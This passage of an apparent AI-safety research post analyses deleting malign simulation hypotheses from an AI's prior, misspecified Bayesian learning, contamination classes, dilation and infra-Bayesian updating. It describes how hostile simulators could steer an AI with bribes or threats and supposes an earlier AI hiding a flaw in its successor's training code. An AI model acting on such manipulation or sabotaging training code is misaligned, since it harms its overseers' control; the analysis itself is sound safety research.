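With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, the risk of deleting the true one is at most 0.9%. The risk is small because the algorithm deletes only hypotheses that the evidence has already made improbable. A filter for hostile agents can delete a hypothesis however probable it is. After the 20 observations in the running example, deleting S would have a 60% chance of discarding the truth, according to the AI's own posterior.

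The assumption about the advisor also filters out some versions of S. The human advisor in S doesn't know about the simulators and might do something that they punish forever. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply to versions of S where this can happen, so a designer who relies on the theorem excludes them without examining any agents. The exclusion does just as much harm if one of those versions is real.

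Plaut and colleagues don't use a list of hypotheses. Their agent asks a mentor what to do when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and it applies what it learns to similar situations. They prove that its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for environments with both traps and infinitely many states.

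The learning may be very slow. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total regret over $t$ steps grows as $t^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n=10$, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps. The assumption that similar situations call for similar actions also excludes S. In S, a scene that looks entirely familiar may call for the opposite action at the critical moment, and the agent would have no reason to ask for help then.

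### Between fear and overconfidence

Kosoy considers a related case, in which the danger comes from programs that the AI runs on an external computer. Most programs are harmless, but one might exploit a hardware flaw and do irreversible damage. If the prior makes the AI too cautious about this, it never runs anything and can't learn. If the prior rules the danger out, it is misspecified (it leaves out something true) and the AI is overconfident. Kosoy hopes for a prior between these extremes that still lets the AI learn approximately everything it needs. Such a prior should be easier to find the more securely engineers build the system.

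Suppose the AI has to run a million programs and one program in a billion would do irreversible damage. The total risk is then about 0.1%. If the results are worth 1% of everything at stake, the AI will go ahead as long as it thinks the rate is below about one in 100 million. The prior can overestimate the danger by up to a factor of ten without stopping the AI from learning. If engineers reduce the true rate to one in a trillion, this factor grows to 10,000.

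The corresponding compromise for S would be a penalty large enough that the AI ignores ordinary threats from simulators, but small enough that evidence could outweigh it. This compromise is harder to find because engineers can make a computer more secure, but they can't make it less likely that the AI is in a simulation. They would also have no failure rates on which to base the penalty.

Even in the case of harmful programs, the compromise may make the AI less capable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that shaping the prior to deal with traps and the side effects of computations might have this effect. Kosoy leaves open whether the loss of capability would be small or whether someone might prove that a significant loss is unavoidable.

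## When the deleted world is the real one

A Bayesian learner that gives the true hypothesis zero weight continues to update as usual. It can still become just as confident, but in whichever remaining hypothesis predicts best, even if that hypothesis predicts badly. The harm depends on how close that hypothesis is to the truth.

### What the AI believes instead

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually stays within a limited set of hypotheses, which need not include the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a broad class of models that the posterior gathers near the survivors with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution $\mu$ and a hypothesis $\nu$, this is

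$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_x\mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)},$$

the average excess log loss per observation of a predictor that uses $\nu$.

Suppose that S (the world run by hostile agents) is real, the filter has deleted it, and from the critical moment on the simulators send an altered picture every time. T (the ordinary world) gives that picture a probability of 0.2, and the coin-toss model B gives it 0.5, so the divergence is 1.61 nats for T and 0.69 for B. After the 20 ordinary observations T has about 4,800 times the weight of B, but each altered picture multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.5, and B overtakes T at the tenth. After 20 altered pictures the AI is more than 99.99% sure that it is watching coin tosses, although the same picture has appeared 20 times in a row. It goes on losing 0.69 nats per observation forever. An AI that had given S a ten-bit penalty instead of deleting it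 would have favoured S after five altered pictures.

B wins because it is vague, and log loss penalizes probabilities near zero so heavily that events a model considers almost impossible can dominate the result, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Jewson also notes that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't fix a wrong model. Deletion is a change to the prior, but once it removes the true world model, it has the effects of a wrong model.

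Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only surviving hypotheses are that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time. These are equally far from the truth. If the AI starts with equal weights, seeing three more heads than tails makes it 93% sure of the 70% hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails averages about 80, so the AI is usually almost certain of one hypothesis. The lead also switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the AI keeps alternating between forecasting heads at about 70% and at about 30%, even though heads comes up half the time.

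An AI that acts on its beliefs also affects which data it sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies such agents and points out that their actions do not always settle either.

### When the predictions still recover

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two learners who see the same data can start with different priors and still come to agree about the future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out the theorem and its proof. Let $P$ be the AI's mixture and $Q$ the true distribution, and let

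$$d_n=\sup_A\bigl|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr|$$

be their largest disagreement about any future event $A$ after $n$ observations. If $P$ gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under $Q$, then $d_n$ goes to zero with probability 1 under $Q$. Two learners each meet this condition relative to the other if, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, they agree on which events are possible.

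A true hypothesis with weight $w$ guarantees the condition, because $P(A)\ge w\,Q(A)$ for every event $A$. Deleting that hypothesis removes the guarantee, but the condition may still hold. If the simulators in S alter a single picture and never interfere again, nothing that can happen in S has probability zero under T. The AI's predictions then still merge with the truth, with an extra loss of about 1.61 nats. If the simulators alter every picture from then on, the endless run of altered pictures has probability zero under both T and B, and the condition fails.

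The outcome can also depend on how quickly the interference fades. For independent measurements with normally distributed errors, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani implies that merging still occurs if the simulators shift the $m$th measurement by an amount proportional to $1/m$, but not if the shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$.

Giving the exact truth zero weight can be nearly harmless if very similar hypotheses remain. In QuantEcon's main example, a learner spreads its prior smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, so the true bias has probability zero. Its forecasts of the entire future never merge with the truth, but its forecast for the next toss still converges to the true probability. A filter for hostile agents is more destructive because it deletes whole families of similar hypotheses. Any similar hypothesis that remained would have to reproduce the agents' behaviour without containing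 them.

### An AI that expects to be calibrated

Among the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% occur. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Choose any rule for selecting forecasts that relies only on information available when the forecaster makes them. Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast among those selected up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the fraction of those events that occurred. If the rule selects infinitely many forecasts, then

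$$p_k-\pi_k\to0$$

with probability 1, according to the forecaster's own prior.

The theorem holds for the filtered prior too, so an AI whose filter has deleted the true world is just as sure of its calibration as one whose filter has kept it. In the example where S is real, the AI comes to forecast a probability of one half for a picture that appears every time. It still gives no credence to this continuing forever.

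Dawid considers this a defect in the Bayesian theory of rational belief. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, forbids giving zero probability to anything that might happen. Dawid would make exceptions only for events that can safely be ignored, which miscalibration can't be. A forecaster also can't correct for past errors, because the prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record: "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." Dawid asked whether some prior could avoid the problem by incorporating the record of its forecasts, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists.

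In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane was less troubled. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

Dawid sees no dilemma when the forecaster is a machine, because its users can treat it as provisional and change it if its predictions fail. The designer of a filter could similarly choose test forecasts in advance, compare them with what happens and restore the deleted hypotheses if the forecasts are wrong. Dawid warns that the revised system isn't guaranteed to do better. Such a test can detect a persistent error, as in the scenario where every later picture is altered, but it can't prevent a single decisive mistake.

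The test also needs outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) finds that without feedback on outcomes, forecasters can't even expect to be calibrated except under special conditions. For a group of events whose order doesn't matter to the forecaster, the condition is that the forecaster regards them as independent.

Whether a filter worsens calibration depends on how often worlds like S are real. After the 20 ordinary observations, an AI that has deleted S is 99.98% sure of T. If the original prior matched how often worlds occur, T would be true in only 40% of such cases. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues more generally that posteriors are reliable over repeated trials only if the prior matches the process that generates the truth. If the simplicity prior gives S far too much probability, the filtered AI could be better calibrated than the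 unfiltered one.

### Fraudsters in the ordinary world

The real world contains fraudsters, hostile states and misaligned AI systems, so a filter that deletes every hypothesis containing a hostile agent deletes T along with S.

Suppose that 5% of the messages an AI reads are scams, but the best surviving model says 0.1%. The excess loss per message is

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999}\approx0.15\text{ nats},$$

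or 148 nats over 1,000 messages. A ten-bit penalty on the true model would cost at most 6.9 nats in total, which the deletion exceeds by the 47th message. By the 1,000th, the evidence favours the deleted model by about $10^{64}$ to one, but no amount of evidence can bring it back.

The AI also makes worse decisions. If acting on a genuine message earns \$5 and acting on a scam costs \$1,000, an AI that believes the 0.1% figure expects to gain about \$4 per message but actually loses about \$45.

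More evidence can make the AI surer of the wrong figure. Suppose the surviving models allow any scam rate from 0 to 0.1%, all equally likely at first. After 1,000 messages, 50 of them scams, the AI is 92% sure the rate is between 0.095% and 0.1%. Its posterior is concentrated near the highest rate the filter allows. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) derives the limiting form of such posteriors and shows they need a different scaling from ordinary ones. In this example, the AI's uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ messages, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$, so it becomes certain of a false answer faster than it would become certain of a true one.

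Statisticians often deal with a wrong model by updating more cautiously. In a method that Jewson reviews, they raise the probability of the data to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of 0.1, the AI in this example would be only 26% sure that the rate is above 0.095%. This makes the AI less overconfident, but it would still rule out any rate above 0.1%. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify another way that departing from Bayes' rule may help a learner when none of its candidate models is true. With either method, someone would still have to put back on the list whatever the filter deleted.

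The loss is 148 nats only if no surviving model has the right rate. A model that contains no scammers could treat scams as random events that make up 5% of messages. It would predict as well as T until the scammers changed their methods in response to the AI's defences. The AI would then need a model of what scammers want.

A comment on the forum post *Formal inner alignment prospectus* describes the resulting dilemma. People need to know what a villain called Dr Nefarious will do, so they ask an AI. If the AI predicts the villain correctly, the villain can influence them through the AI's answer, because the answer depends on what the villain chooses. If the answer doesn't depend on the villain's choices, it is useless as a prediction. The only other option is not to ask. A filter that deletes all hypotheses containing Dr Nefarious makes the AI's answers useless in this way, even when the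 villain is real.

### Evolution, developers and earlier AIs

A filter that checks only precursors, the agents who could have prevented the AI from existing, ignores most real villains. Someone who starts sending scams after the AI is running, for example, is not a precursor. But the filter still has to exempt every precursor in T, which is why PreDCA's classifier has benign and irrelevant classes.

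Evolution needs an exemption if the detector counts it as an agent, which could well happen under Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. Natural selection produced the developers and could have produced something else. The developers also need an exemption, even any who mean harm, because if the filter deleted every hypothesis containing a malicious developer, the AI could not learn that this person exists.

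The exemption for earlier AIs has become broad, because developers now use their current AIs to help write the code for the next ones. An AI that helps write its successor's code could have prevented that successor from existing by writing something else. Without the exemption, a filter for non-human precursors would delete the true world model of almost any AI built this way.

With the exemption, the filter keeps T even if an earlier AI has hidden a flaw in the training code, so the new AI can learn about the flaw. But S also passes if its simulators are AIs whose makers died out long ago, because they too are earlier AIs. To tell the two cases apart, the classifier would have to consider not only what an AI is but also whether it is in the developers' data centre, as in T, or computes that data centre, as in S.

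Kosoy's revised rule, which deletes any hypothesis with more than one user, doesn't avoid this problem. An automated tester that reads the new AI's answers and replies within a second has a faster feedback loop with the AI than any person does, so a capable tester could count as a second user in T.

Even a classifier with a very low error rate would probably delete T if it had to judge enough people. About 8 billion people are alive, and many of them could in principle have prevented the AI's creation. If the classifier had a one-in-a-billion chance of mistaking each person for an alien simulator, and its errors were independent, it would raise eight false alarms on average. A single false alarm is enough to delete T, so T would survive only about once in 3,000 trials. For a 99% chance of keeping T, the error rate would have to be below about one in 800 billion. A full simulation contains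 the same people, so the false alarms would delete S too and leave the AI with poor models such as B.

PreDCA reduces this risk by deleting a hypothesis only when a precursor is definitely not exempt. However, a stricter standard lets more simulators through the filter.

### If the AI really is in a hostile simulation

If S is true, the filter deletes the true hypothesis even when it works perfectly. In the 2021 discussion with Christiano, Kosoy gave a reason not to worry about this. If no malign simulation hypothesis gives a much shorter description of our physics, malign hypotheses should not greatly outweigh the true one. If one does, we are almost certainly in such a simulation, and we have bigger problems than AI risk, partly because the simulators will probably switch everything off once the part that matters to their attack is over.

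On this view, the filter makes serious mistakes only in worlds where little depends on them. Christiano objected that the argument needs a very close match between the prior that designers write down and what people really believe, and that attackers would exploit the differences. Kosoy thought a good enough match was possible, but later wrote in a note added to the original argument that it was wrong.

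One weakness is that a malign hypothesis can gain weight without explaining any physics, by explaining why the AI finds itself at a moment when an attack would benefit the attacker. That explanation gives everyone else little reason to think they are in a simulation. An AI in T could therefore become convinced of S while the people around it rightly remain unconvinced. Soto made a similar point to a reader who argued that no safety proposal could work if we were probably in an adversary's simulation. The danger exists whether or not we are in one, because the AI might believe we are either way.

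Even if the stakes in S are low, that is not evidence that S is false. A designer who deletes S because the AI is easier to control without it is choosing a belief for its convenience. Wyeth's former objection, that an AI giving most of its weight to S might be right, applies fully here.

The reader who doubted that anyone could be 95% sure of such arguments also raised a related dilemma. If Kosoy would come to believe in the simulators after studying the question, perhaps Kosoy is on their side. If not, a capable AI with a humanlike prior shouldn't believe in them either. Kosoy replied that the argument's force depends on who is considering it, because simulators have more reason to deceive some people than others. The AI and its user could therefore both reason well and still disagree.

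Designers have to choose some prior, and correcting a known bias in it is not wishful thinking. But the correction should match the size of the bias. If a simplicity prior favours S by 40 bits because it leaves out something the simulators know, the remedy is a penalty of 40 bits. Deleting S would be justified only if S were impossible, and neither Kosoy nor Christiano claims it is.

### Keeping simulations in beliefs and out of decisions

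A possible compromise is to keep the flagged hypotheses when the AI makes predictions and ignore them when it acts. The AI reports forecasts from the full mixture, but chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\nu\notin F}w_\nu(x)\,V_\nu(a),$$

where $F$ is the set of flagged hypotheses and $V_\nu(a)$ is the expected value of the action under hypothesis $\nu$. The table applies this to an even-odds bet on the picture at the critical moment.

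| | Forecast for the usual picture | Probability it acts on | Average result if T is true | Result if S is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep S throughout | 0.32 | 0.32 | Loses 60% of its stake | Wins its stake |
| Delete S | 0.80 | 0.80 | Gains 60% of its stake | Loses its stake |
| Keep S for forecasts only | 0.32 | 0.80 | Gains 60% of its stake | Loses its stake |

An AI that follows the compromise acts exactly like one that has deleted S, but it still keeps track of the evidence. If the altered picture appears, its reported weight on S rises from 60% to 88%, and its designers can see that something is wrong.

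Forecasting 32% while betting at 80% looks inconsistent. If the AI also accepted bets at its forecast, someone could buy a ticket from it for 32 cents that pays \$1 if the usual picture appears, then sell the ticket back for 80 cents. The inconsistency disappears if the AI bets only at 80%. One can then interpret the sum above as a statement about the AI's values, where the AI believes S is probably true but doesn't care what its actions achieve if S is true.

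Whether that indifference is reasonable depends on the stakes, as Matolcsi suggested. If S has $R$ times the weight of T, an AI that cares about both worlds can safely ignore S only if less than $1/R$ as much depends on its choice there as in T. With the example's weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that limit is two thirds, and the stakes in S are plausibly below it if the simulation stops a minute later. If simulations outweigh the real world by a trillion to one, the limit is a trillionth. The people in those simulations might matter more than that, especially if the simulators let them live on.

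A firm policy of ignoring simulators may also discourage them from running the simulation. They run it to influence the AI's decisions, so they have less reason to run it if they can predict that the AI will ignore them. Deleting S would discourage them just as well, but would also hide any evidence that S is true.

The compromise is weakest when the AI's main job is to give advice. Matolcsi's Oracle makes no decisions, and the simulators succeed because people act on its forecasts. The Oracle would have to report both a 60% chance that the world is a simulation and an 80% chance that the usual picture is correct if it isn't. People could then decide how much weight to give S, but they would need the same reliable detector that the filter needs to separate the two cases.

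The compromise would be absurd if it applied to all hostile agents. The AI would correctly predict that 5% of messages are scams, act as if only 0.1% were, and knowingly lose \$45 per message. The designer has to ignore only the hypotheses in which hostile agents compute the AI's observations, and keep those in which they just send it messages.

Kosoy's reader suggested a version for AIs that have no explicit list of hypotheses. Designers would train the AI to dislike revising its whole picture of reality because of arguments about simulations, and to stop and ask for guidance if another goal led it towards such thoughts. Kosoy could imagine something like this but said it would not be trivial. This training would also make the AI less able to notice if it really was in a simulation.

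## Contamination models as an alternative to deletion

A designer who can't decide whether to give S (the world run by hostile agents) 60% of the weight or none can use a set of priors instead of a single one. Robust Bayesian statisticians do this when they doubt a prior. They update every prior in the set and report the range of answers. One standard set, the contamination class, contains both the AI's original prior and one very close to the prior that filtering produces.

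### From contaminated data to contaminated priors

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber modeled measurements that include some gross errors. Each measurement has probability $1-\varepsilon$ of coming from a trusted distribution, such as a bell curve, and probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from another distribution, which could be anything. Huber looked for the estimate with the best worst-case accuracy, which resembles an ordinary average but limits how far any single measurement can pull the result. *Minimax tests and the Neyman-Pearson lemma for capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) extended the worst-case approach to choosing between two hypotheses that the statistician knows only approximately.

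The same idea works for priors. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits Huber with first working out, also in 1973, how far a posterior probability can move when the prior is contaminated. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, developed the method. The contamination class contains every prior of the form

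$$(1-\varepsilon)\,Q+\varepsilon P.$$

Here $Q$ is the trusted prior, $\varepsilon$ is the amount of error the designer thinks $Q$ could have, and $P$ is the contaminating part. In the simplest version, $P$ can be any distribution.

Berger and Berliner also studied reducing the class to a single prior by picking the member that gives the data the highest probability. That doesn't help separate T (the ordinary world) from S, because before the critical moment a prior with all its contamination on S gives the data the same probability as one with all its contamination on T.

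### The range of the posterior

Let $A$ be a set of hypotheses and $x$ the data. Write $q_A$ for the trusted prior's contribution to $A$, which is the sum of $Q_\nu\,\nu(x)$ over the hypotheses in $A$, and $q$ for the same sum over all hypotheses. Write $p_A$ and $p_{\bar A}$ for the contributions of $P$ inside and outside $A$. The posterior probability of $A$ is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)q_A+\varepsilon p_A}{(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon p_A+\varepsilon p_{\bar A}}.$$

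This fraction rises with $p_A$ and falls with $p_{\bar A}$. To make it as large as possible, put all of $P$ on the hypothesis in $A$ that fits the data best. To make it as small as possible, put all of $P$ on the best-fitting hypothesis outside $A$. If $M_A$ and $M_{\bar A}$ are the probabilities that these two hypotheses give to the data, the bounds are

$$\text{upper}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)q_A+\varepsilon M_A}{(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon M_A},\qquad \text{lower}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)q_A}{(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon M_{\bar A}}.$$

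*Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* (Walley, 2002) gives these formulas and traces an equivalent formula to Huber. *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) gives a more general upper bound that covers many other sets of priors.

### A filter sets the contamination to zero

Suppose that a filter deletes hypotheses with total weight $d$ from the prior $w$. Let $w'$ be the filtered prior, and let $f$ be the deleted part, rescaled so that its weights add up to 1. Then

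$$w=(1-d)\,w'+d\,f.$$

The original prior is therefore a contaminated version of the filtered one, with $\varepsilon=d$. In the running example, $d$ is 0.3, $f$ is S alone, and $w'$ gives T a weight of 0.29 and the coin-toss model B a weight of 0.71. The methods differ only in what they do with $\varepsilon$ and the contaminating part:

| Method | $\varepsilon$ | Contaminating part | Posterior of T after 20 observations |
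|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0 | None | 0.9998 |
| Ten-bit penalty | 0.0004 | S | 0.998 |
| Ordinary Bayes | 0.3 | S | 0.40 |
| Robust Bayes | 0.3 | Anything | 0.40 to 0.9999 |

The lower end of the robust range equals the ordinary posterior, because T's probability is lowest when all the contamination belongs to S. The upper end is slightly above the filter's answer, because all the contamination could instead belong to T.

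Ordinary data don't close this gap. T's probability lies between 0.20 and 0.50 before any observations, between 0.37 and 0.91 after 5, and between 0.40 and 0.99 after 10. With more observations before the critical moment, the upper end approaches 1 and the lower end stays at 0.40. B's range does shrink over the 20 observations, from between 0.5 and 0.8 to between 0.0001 and 0.0003, because B predicts them badly.

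If the usual picture appears at the critical moment, S is ruled out and T's probability is at least 0.9998. If the altered picture appears, T's probability could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.9998. No number of altered pictures can raise the lower bound for S above zero, because the trusted prior gives S no weight. After 20 of them, the probability of S could still be anywhere from 0 to almost exactly 1.

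Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, a 2021 paper, treats it as one of two famous problems with updating sets of probabilities. In this example, giving S a weight of just 0.001 in the trusted prior removes the problem, because the same 20 pictures then raise the lower bound for S above 0.999999. A designer who uses a contamination class should therefore penalise S in the trusted prior instead of deleting it.

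### Choosing a large epsilon

Walley proves a guarantee that would appeal to a designer who doesn't trust the filter. If $\varepsilon$ is 10/19, slightly more than one half, then whichever hypothesis is true, the chance of seeing data that lower its upper probability to 5% or less is at most 5%. The same holds if both 5% figures are replaced by any other figure up to 10%. The guarantee holds for any trusted prior, including one that gives the true hypothesis no weight. An AI would therefore be unlikely to dismiss the true hypothesis even if its filter had deleted it.

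The drawback of contamination models is that their conclusions can be extremely cautious. In one of Walley's examples, someone draws six marbles from a bag, putting each one back, and only the last is red. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would give a probability of 1/16 to the hypothesis that at least half the marbles are red. The contamination class gives a range of 0.015 to 0.458. If only one marble drawn is red, it takes 12 draws for the upper figure to fall below 5%.

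In another example, all 11 patients on a new treatment in a clinical trial recovered and the single patient on the old one did not. With a uniform prior, the probability that the old treatment is at least as good is 1/91, which Walley considers unreasonably low because only one patient received the old treatment. The contamination class gives an upper probability of 0.466 for the same event.

### Too many hypotheses to contaminate

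The running example has only three hypotheses, but a list of every computable hypothesis includes programs that replay everything the AI has seen so far and then make an arbitrary prediction. Each such program gives the data a probability of 1. The simplicity prior gives these programs almost no weight because they are long, but an unrestricted $P$ can put all its weight on them.

Suppose the trusted prior still contains only T and B, but the contamination can go to any program. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the probability that the 21st observation will be the usual one lies between 0.006 and 0.998. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only delays the problem. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the range after 100 usual observations is 0.00005 to 0.99999. The AI gets less certain the more it sees, because each observation lowers the probability of the whole sequence under T, while its probability under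 the recording stays at 1.

T's own weight causes a further difficulty. The example gives T a weight of 0.29 in the trusted prior, but a world that takes 500 bits to describe has a weight of about $2^{-500}$. If T is such a world, $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-100}$, and all of $\varepsilon$ goes to S, S outweighs T by a factor of about $2^{400}$.

Statisticians avoid such results by restricting $P$. Sivaganesan requires the contaminated prior to keep a single peak in the same place as the trusted one. In the main example, an unknown number has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The statistician takes one measurement with an error variance of 1 and finds the interval that has a posterior probability of 95% under the trusted prior. The formulas above give the range of that probability for unrestricted contamination, and Sivaganesan calculated it for the restricted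 kind:

| Measurement | Any contamination | Contamination that keeps a single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3.0 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

The restriction helps a great deal when the measurement agrees with the trusted prior and less when it is surprising.

A list of programs has no peak, so a designer of world models would need a different restriction. One candidate is a band, a type of class that Sivaganesan traces to a 1981 paper by DeRobertis and Hartigan. A band lets each hypothesis's prior weight vary by at most a factor of $c$ above or below its original value. The posterior odds of any set of hypotheses can then change by at most a factor of $c^2$, however much data arrive. The recording can't dominate the posterior, because its prior weight stays within a factor of $c$ of its tiny original value.

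The band can also apply to the flagged hypotheses alone. If the designer thinks that S deserves a penalty of between zero and ten bits, the posterior of T after 20 observations lies between 0.40 and 0.998. The designer needs less knowledge to set a band than to set an exact penalty. But if the simplicity prior might favour S by 100 bits, the band has to be 100 bits wide, and it will usually leave open whether the AI is in T or S.

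### Evidence that widens the range whatever it shows

In 1993 Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed an odder effect, called dilation. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that the probability of a fatal disease is one half, then offers a blood test. Whatever the test shows, the probability will then range from 0 to 1. They ask whether it would be rational to pay to avoid the test.

Hostile agents can create the same situation. Suppose an action has an even chance of being safe, and the AI is about to read a message that reports whether it is. The message is always right in T, while the simulators always reverse it in S. After the 20 observations, the probability of S is a number $s$ between 0 and 0.6, and B no longer matters. The message is as likely to read "safe" in T as in S, so reading it provides no evidence about $s$. The probability that the action is safe becomes $1-s$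 if the message reads "safe", which ranges from 0.4 to 1, and $s$ if it reads "unsafe", which ranges from 0 to 0.6. Whichever message the AI reads, this probability goes from exactly one half to a wide range that includes one half.

*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) gives an exact condition for a medical test to cause dilation. A test is useless if its sensitivity, the chance that it detects the illness in a sick person, and its specificity, the chance that it clears a healthy one, add up to 1. A test causes dilation when its possible error rates include some that would make it useless and some that would not. The AI's message meets this condition because it is useless if $s$ is exactly one half. If $\varepsilon$ were below 2/9, $s$ could not reach one half and dilation would not occur.

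The effect also arises outside thought experiments. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an influential study recommended chest scans for detecting the disease because they picked up 96.5% of the cases found by a standard laboratory test. The laboratory test also made errors, so the scans' true error rates were uncertain. Obradović and Ziegler found that the data were consistent with dilation. If dilation did occur, a doctor who updated using every possible error rate would have become less certain whether a patient had the disease after either scan result.

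### Acting on the worst case

The usual rule for an AI with a range of probabilities is to find each action's lowest expected value over all the distributions in the set, then take the action whose lowest value is highest. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this worst-case rule from simple axioms about preferences.

At the critical moment, the AI can bet on the picture at even odds. When the contamination can go to T, S or B, the probability of the usual picture ranges from 0.32 to 0.80. In the worst case, betting on it loses 36% of the stake on average and betting against it loses 60%, so the worst-case AI doesn't bet. The ordinary Bayesian and the filtered AI both bet, and each loses in one of the two worlds. The worst-case AI avoids both losses but gives up a 60% gain if T is true. The cautious imitator described earlier would ask a human at this point, which at least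 produces some evidence.

The rule protects an AI from bribes but not from threats. An AI with only a ten-bit penalty on S accepts the earlier action that gains 1,000 units in S and loses one unit in T. A worst-case AI refuses, because the worst prior for this action gives S no weight, which makes its value $-1$. But suppose refusing loses 1,000 units in S, while complying loses one unit in T. In the worst case S has a probability of 0.6, so the expected loss from refusing is 600 and the AI complies. Simulators who knew that an AI followed this rule could therefore control it with threats. A filter that deletes S protects against both bribes and threats.

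A more permissive rule, called maximality, rejects an action only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. It allows the AI to give in to threats but doesn't require it to. In the betting example, it allows all three choices.

Dilation also makes the worst-case rule harmful. Suppose acting on the message is worth 9 units if the action is safe and 0 if it isn't, while refusing to act is always worth 4.

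| | Probability that the action is safe | Worst-case value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the message | 0.5 | 4.5 | Act |
| The message reads "safe" | 0.4 to 1 | 3.6 | Refuse |
| The message reads "unsafe" | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | Refuse |

The AI would act without reading the message, but refuses after reading it, even if the message reports that the action is safe. If it foresees this, it should give up as much as half a unit to avoid reading a free message. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Similarly, Obradović and Ziegler prove that if a test causes dilation, a doctor who follows the worst-case rule is never better off updating on it than ignoring it, and is worse off after at least one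 of the two results.

### An update that keeps the other branch

The AI in the table goes wrong because it considers each message separately. It could have planned, before reading anything, to act whichever message it received. That plan is worth 4.5 for every value of $s$, because any loss from the simulators' lie after one message is offset by a gain after the other.

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism keeps the worst-case rule but changes the update so that the AI sticks to its best plan. Each member of the set is a pair: $m$, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, and $b$, a constant amount of value. The value of a plan is the lowest sum of $b$ and its expected value under $m$. When the AI learns that an event $E$ has happened, it doesn't throw away the outcomes outside $E$. It moves their value into the constant:

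$$(m,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\Bigl(m\text{ restricted to }E,\;\;b+\int_{\text{not }E} g\,dm\Bigr).$$

Here $g$ is the value the AI would have received outside $E$ by following its plan. A final step rescales all the pairs by the same amounts, which doesn't affect the choice.

If the message reads "safe", then for a given $s$ the other message had a probability of one half, and acting after it would have been worth $9s$ on average, so $b$ becomes $4.5s$. Acting now adds $4.5(1-s)$, for a total of 4.5 whatever $s$ is. Refusing now adds 2, for a total of $2+4.5s$, which is 2 in the worst case. Acting has the higher worst-case total, so the AI acts, as it had planned.

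Economists have proposed other repairs. Obradović and Ziegler mention two recent update rules, one by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer and one by Rui Tang, that prevent dilation. The infra-Bayesian rule still lets the probabilities spread out, but removes the reason to avoid information. It requires the AI to keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose. It also doesn't stop threats, which exploit the worst-case decision rule rather than the update.

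### Learning when hypotheses are only partly specified

A contamination class represents uncertainty about the weights on hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism can also make each hypothesis a credal set that describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. A household robot's hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how furniture moves but only a range of probabilities for what people do. Such a hypothesis can be true without describing anybody's brain, which makes a grain of truth much easier to obtain.

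Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, ask how well an AI can learn with such hypotheses. In every round the AI picks an action, and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The adversary can take everything that has happened so far into account. If $r$ is the reward and $h^*(a)$ is the set of distributions that the true hypothesis allows after action $a$, the regret over $N$ rounds is

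$$N\max_a\min_{\mu\in h^*(a)}\mathbb E_\mu[r]\;-\;\text{expected total reward}.$$

The AI therefore competes with the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, not the best reward possible in hindsight. For some problems of this kind, hindsight regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

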